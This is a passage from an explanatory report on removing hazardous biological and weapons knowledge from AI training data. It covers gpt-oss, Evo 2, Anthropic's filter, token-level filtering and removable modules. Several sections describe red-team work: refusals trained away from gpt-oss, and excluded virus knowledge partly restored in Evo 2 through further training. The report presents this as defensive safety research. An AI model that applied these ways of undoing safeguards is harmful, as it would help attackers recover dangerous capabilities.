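Roland and colleagues propose keeping the knowledge in a removable part of the model. During training, text on virology mainly adjusts a small module set aside for it, which the developer can later switch off for the public and leave on for approved researchers. The developer then needs one training run rather than one for each filtered model. The method also works better than filtering when labels are poor. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the filtered model still did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, while the model with modules did as well as one that had completed 60%. A developer could publish the weights without the sensitive modules, though Roland and colleagues warn that there may be no way to cleanly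 separate subjects that overlap heavily.

Filtering can also be used to remove knowledge for reasons unrelated to safety. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment techniques can serve censors, points out that the same methods can remove historical events or political viewpoints from training data. China's rules already require providers to check their training data for forbidden content. Users can see a refusal, but a model trained without any mention of an event gives no sign that someone removed that information. These omissions can also spread to other models, because developers who train on a public dataset may not know what someone had already filtered out.

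## gpt-oss and Evo 2: released models with hazardous data removed

O'Brien and colleagues built their filtered models for an experiment, but in 2025 two organisations also left hazardous data out of models meant for wide use. OpenAI reduced the biology in the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight language model, and found no clear sign that this made the model worse at biology. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, left many viruses out of the training data of Evo 2, a language model of DNA. Evo 2 was clearly bad at predicting the missing viruses, but further training restored some of that ability. Newer methods remove knowledge more precisely, though researchers have tested them only on fairly small models.

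### What OpenAI took out

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, add that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half.

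OpenAI's filter targets particular documents, unlike halving a dataset, which also removes harmless biology. OpenAI published neither the filter nor the share of text it removed.

### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. That score is little evidence that an open-weight model is safe, since an attacker can train the refusals away. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

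The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on general science questions. They then trained it to use a web browser for biology tasks, using public question sets, material from experts, and laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find.

The retrained gpt-oss did better than human experts at answering long written questions about biological threats, but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of biological risk. A model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and did worse on OpenAI's three other biology tests. On four tests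 run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High".

Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as giving up on a promising approach too soon.

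OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would give attackers little they didn't already have. On most of the biology tests, at least one of three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) came close to the retrained gpt-oss. The real gap was probably even smaller, because Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the Chinese models. OpenAI's argument is fair for a single release, but every developer can make the same one. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases, each a small step beyond the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out.

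OpenAI had three outside reviewers examine its method. They made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

### Half the biology, about the same score

OpenAI had not halved the biology data for its closed model o4-mini, so Wallace and colleagues expected it to do better than gpt-oss at biology. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two were about equally good at both general tasks and biology.

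Wallace and colleagues saw in this the encouraging possibility that an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But the comparison is weak evidence about filtering, because the two models may differ in other ways that affect their performance on biology, and the test was of the halved datasets, not the filter. Nobody at OpenAI reported putting the removed documents back to see what the model would learn from them, so the "worst case" left out the attack that would have tested the filter most directly. Wallace and colleagues list this among the study's limitations, because many harmful abilities depend on knowledge and the extra training mainly improved the model's behaviour and use of tools.

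O'Brien found OpenAI's result hard to square with more favourable ones from EleutherAI and Anthropic. One likely reason is that halving a dataset removes far less knowledge than it seems to. Suppose a fact appears in n documents and each has a one in two chance of staying in the training data. The chance that at least one of them stays is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

If half the data is removed at random, a fact that appears in five documents has a 97% chance of surviving in at least one of them, so halving the data mostly affects facts that were already rare. If a filter instead catches 98% of the documents, as O'Brien's keyword list did in testing, the chance falls to about 10%.

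### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 works much like a language model but is trained on DNA, a sequence of four letters, instead of text. It learned to predict the next letter in the genomes of bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Garyk Brixi and colleagues describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025). The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and the training data contained about 9 trillion letters. Biologists can use the model to estimate whether a mutation is harmful or to generate new sequences.

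Someone might use Evo 2 to alter a dangerous virus, so Brixi and colleagues left out of its training data the viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans and other animals, plants and fungi. The researchers kept bacteria-infecting viruses, which don't infect people. Sorting genomes is much easier than sorting web pages, because genome databases record what each sequence is, so there is no need to infer it from the text.

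One way to measure the resulting gap is perplexity, which shows how uncertain the model is about each letter:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here N is the length of the sequence and p is the probability the model assigned to the correct letter, based on the letters before it. A model that always predicted the next letter with certainty and was right would score 1, and one that gave all four letters equal probability would score 4. Evo 2's perplexity was high on viruses absent from its training data. The model was also poor at predicting how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses.

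Brixi and colleagues took this as a sign that the exclusion had worked. The exclusion also makes the model of little use to people developing vaccines or studying the viruses that infect crops.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (November 2025), James Black and colleagues tested how well the exclusion holds up. They trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, then tested it on other such viruses held out of this training. It predicted their sequences better than the original model did. It also outperformed a copy further trained on viruses that infect bacteria, so the improvement came from the missing kind of data and not just from more training. On one task relevant to misuse, the model did somewhat better than chance. Further training had therefore undone part of the exclusion. But predicting a sequence does not amount to producing a working virus, and the study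 doesn't show that the model could help someone do that.

### Data an attacker can download

How long a gap lasts depends heavily on how easily an attacker can find the missing data. Virus genomes are easy to find because many are in public databases, already labelled and in the form the model learns from. They are also short. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters, roughly ten pages of print. For the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied, which were also trained without virus data, less than $100 of computing restored nearly all the lost performance.

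Hazardous knowledge in ordinary language is more scattered. An attacker has to find the right papers among millions, and a beginner may not know which ones matter. This may partly explain why O'Brien's 6.9-billion-parameter models still hadn't caught up after training on 305 million tokens of biology papers. But a filter can only remove documents the developer had collected, mostly from the public web. An attacker could in principle collect them again, so the filter protects only by making the attacker find and sort them.

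Some knowledge isn't on the web. For one test of gpt-oss, OpenAI asked scientists to write out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't available online. Every model tested, including the retrained gpt-oss, did worse than a strong human expert at fixing errors in these procedures. Data filtering did not cause that gap, and an attacker can't close it by downloading more papers.

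### Can a model work out what is missing?

A model may still learn a fact after every document that states it is removed, because other documents can contain hints. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between known cities and an unknown one, identified only by a code number. One distance narrows the unknown city's position to a circle on the map, and three are usually enough to determine it.

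The training text never said the city was Paris, but the model could name it when asked and answer other questions about it, without examples in the prompt or writing out its reasoning. In other tests, models learned whether a coin was biased from the results of individual tosses, and worked out mathematical functions from pairs of inputs and outputs.

This is good evidence that a model can combine facts from separate training examples, but weaker evidence that it could reconstruct a filtered field of science. The models were unreliable, especially the smaller one and on complicated patterns. They had also already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect it with a new label. A model with no virology in its training data has no comparable knowledge to connect the hints to. However, newer models reason much better, so these failures are little guide to what a current model could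 infer.

### Anthropic's filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried filtering at Anthropic on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each. Filtering reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gets 25%, the filter removed

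$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 33\%$$

of what the model knew beyond guessing. Scores on general knowledge, ordinary science, code and prose didn't fall significantly. But the unfiltered model was less than nine points better than guessing, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove, and a third of a small amount may not be a useful guide to what would happen in a leading model. Chen and colleagues left the effect of further training to later work.

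Chen and colleagues' choice of filter also shows that a classifier's test scores can be misleading. The most accurate of their six classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, scored 0.96 on the F1 measure but was too expensive to run on all the training data. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. When they used the small model first and Sonnet second, the models trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than those trained on unfiltered data. Sonnet had also written the documents used to test the classifiers, and Chen and colleagues suspect that these were too different from real web pages.

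### Filtering one word at a time

A document filter has to keep or drop each document as a whole, but language models can learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from a few phrases in otherwise English documents. A model could likewise learn a medical fact from a news story, and dropping the story to prevent this would also remove the rest of its text.

Rathi and Radford filtered training data token by token, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. In one version, the model can read a medical word but doesn't learn to predict it. In the other, a blank marker replaces the word, so the model can't use it as context either. The second version was much harder to undo.

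The difficult part is deciding which words are medical. "Virus" may refer to an infection or to a computer program, and all three words in "insert the catheter" should be labelled medical. To produce examples, Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can describe. They chose 600 features connected with medicine and labelled a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two. Neighbouring words only had to activate one feature weakly, so whole phrases were labelled. They then trained a small classifier on these examples and used it to label the rest of the training data.

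The largest token-filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Their free-form answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model's. One wrote that bone cysts were a type of bacteria. The models were slightly worse at biology but not noticeably worse at other subjects. These results are impressive, but it is easier to keep medical ability out of a small model that would know little medicine anyway than out of a model that can read papers and reason about them.

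### Knowledge in a removable part

Roland and colleagues put their removable modules in every layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. The output of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the large shared part, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, but in their main experiment the shared part learned from it only about half the time.

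With four sensitive subjects, a single training run gives 16 (2⁴) versions of the model, while filtering would take 16 runs to produce the same range. In a small test on children's stories, the modular model with a topic's module switched off did about as well on that topic as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. The figure was 65% with filtering and 99% with the module on. The 61% is high because most of what it takes to predict a children's story is the same for every topic.

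*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a related method by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. It compared the method with two ordinary filters, one that dropped only the biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The method gave a better balance between forgetting biology and keeping everything else than either filter did. Unlabelled biology articles still mainly changed the removable part of the model, which matters because nobody can label trillions of tokens without mistakes.

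Developers still have reasons to hesitate. Roland and colleagues don't know whether refusal training and other later stages would weaken the separation between the modules and the rest of the model. They also measured only how well the models predict text, not how much the models could help an attacker. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same work, says the company hasn't used the method in any production models and isn't sure it ever will.

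### Keeping the knowledge and marking it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that removing hazardous knowledge makes a model worse at recognising what it should refuse. They put a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training text, then taught the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it wasn't. Users can't supply the marker, because the provider controls how their input is converted into tokens.

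On a model with 14 billion parameters, this reduced correct answers about hazardous biology from 79.2% to 17.9%, while general knowledge accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. The 17.9% is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. Ordinary refusal training reduced correct answers about hazardous biology to 1.9%, but general knowledge accuracy fell to 47.9%. When the questions had no answer options, the marked model refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, which is better than the 48% after ordinary refusal training but would still frustrate a virology student.

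Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Models that learned more of the hazardous material were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, though the correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 runs). This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. But those models only had to recognise a subject they had hardly seen, and they were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. Filtering may therefore be enough for a model to refuse a whole subject, while refusing only the dangerous part takes some knowledge of that part. This case for keeping hazardous knowledge hardly matters for an open-weight model, because the knowledge would still be in the weights. Lee and colleagues designed their method only for closed models.

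### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Outsiders can rarely judge from such documents how well the filtering works. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about their filtering.

Anthropic described its 2025 experiment in some detail but has said less about what it did next. An employee who works on preventing misuse later wrote on social media that narrow filtering had little effect on a model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, and that broad filtering would remove too much useful science. The company preferred its classifiers, partly because a model with search tools can look up what it never learned. The post gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell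 whether the filter was poor or the task was too hard.

Chinese developers of open-weight models disclose some filtering too. Alibaba's 2025 report on its Qwen3 models describes how the team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety, and used the labels to choose the training mix. This description doesn't reveal how much hazardous biology the team removed, if any. The checks on training data that China's rules require are mainly for illegal and politically forbidden content, so data could pass them and still contain a lot of virology.

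Outsiders can test what a released model knows, but it may score low because it is refusing, because it is weak at science in general, or because the developer filtered its data. Training away the refusals, as OpenAI did, rules out refusal. To measure the filter's effect, researchers also need a matching model trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues released both filtered and unfiltered models, along with copies saved before the final stage of training. OpenAI has released no unfiltered version of gpt-oss. Evo 2 is easier to check because the Arc Institute published its training data, so anyone can confirm that the viruses aren't in it.
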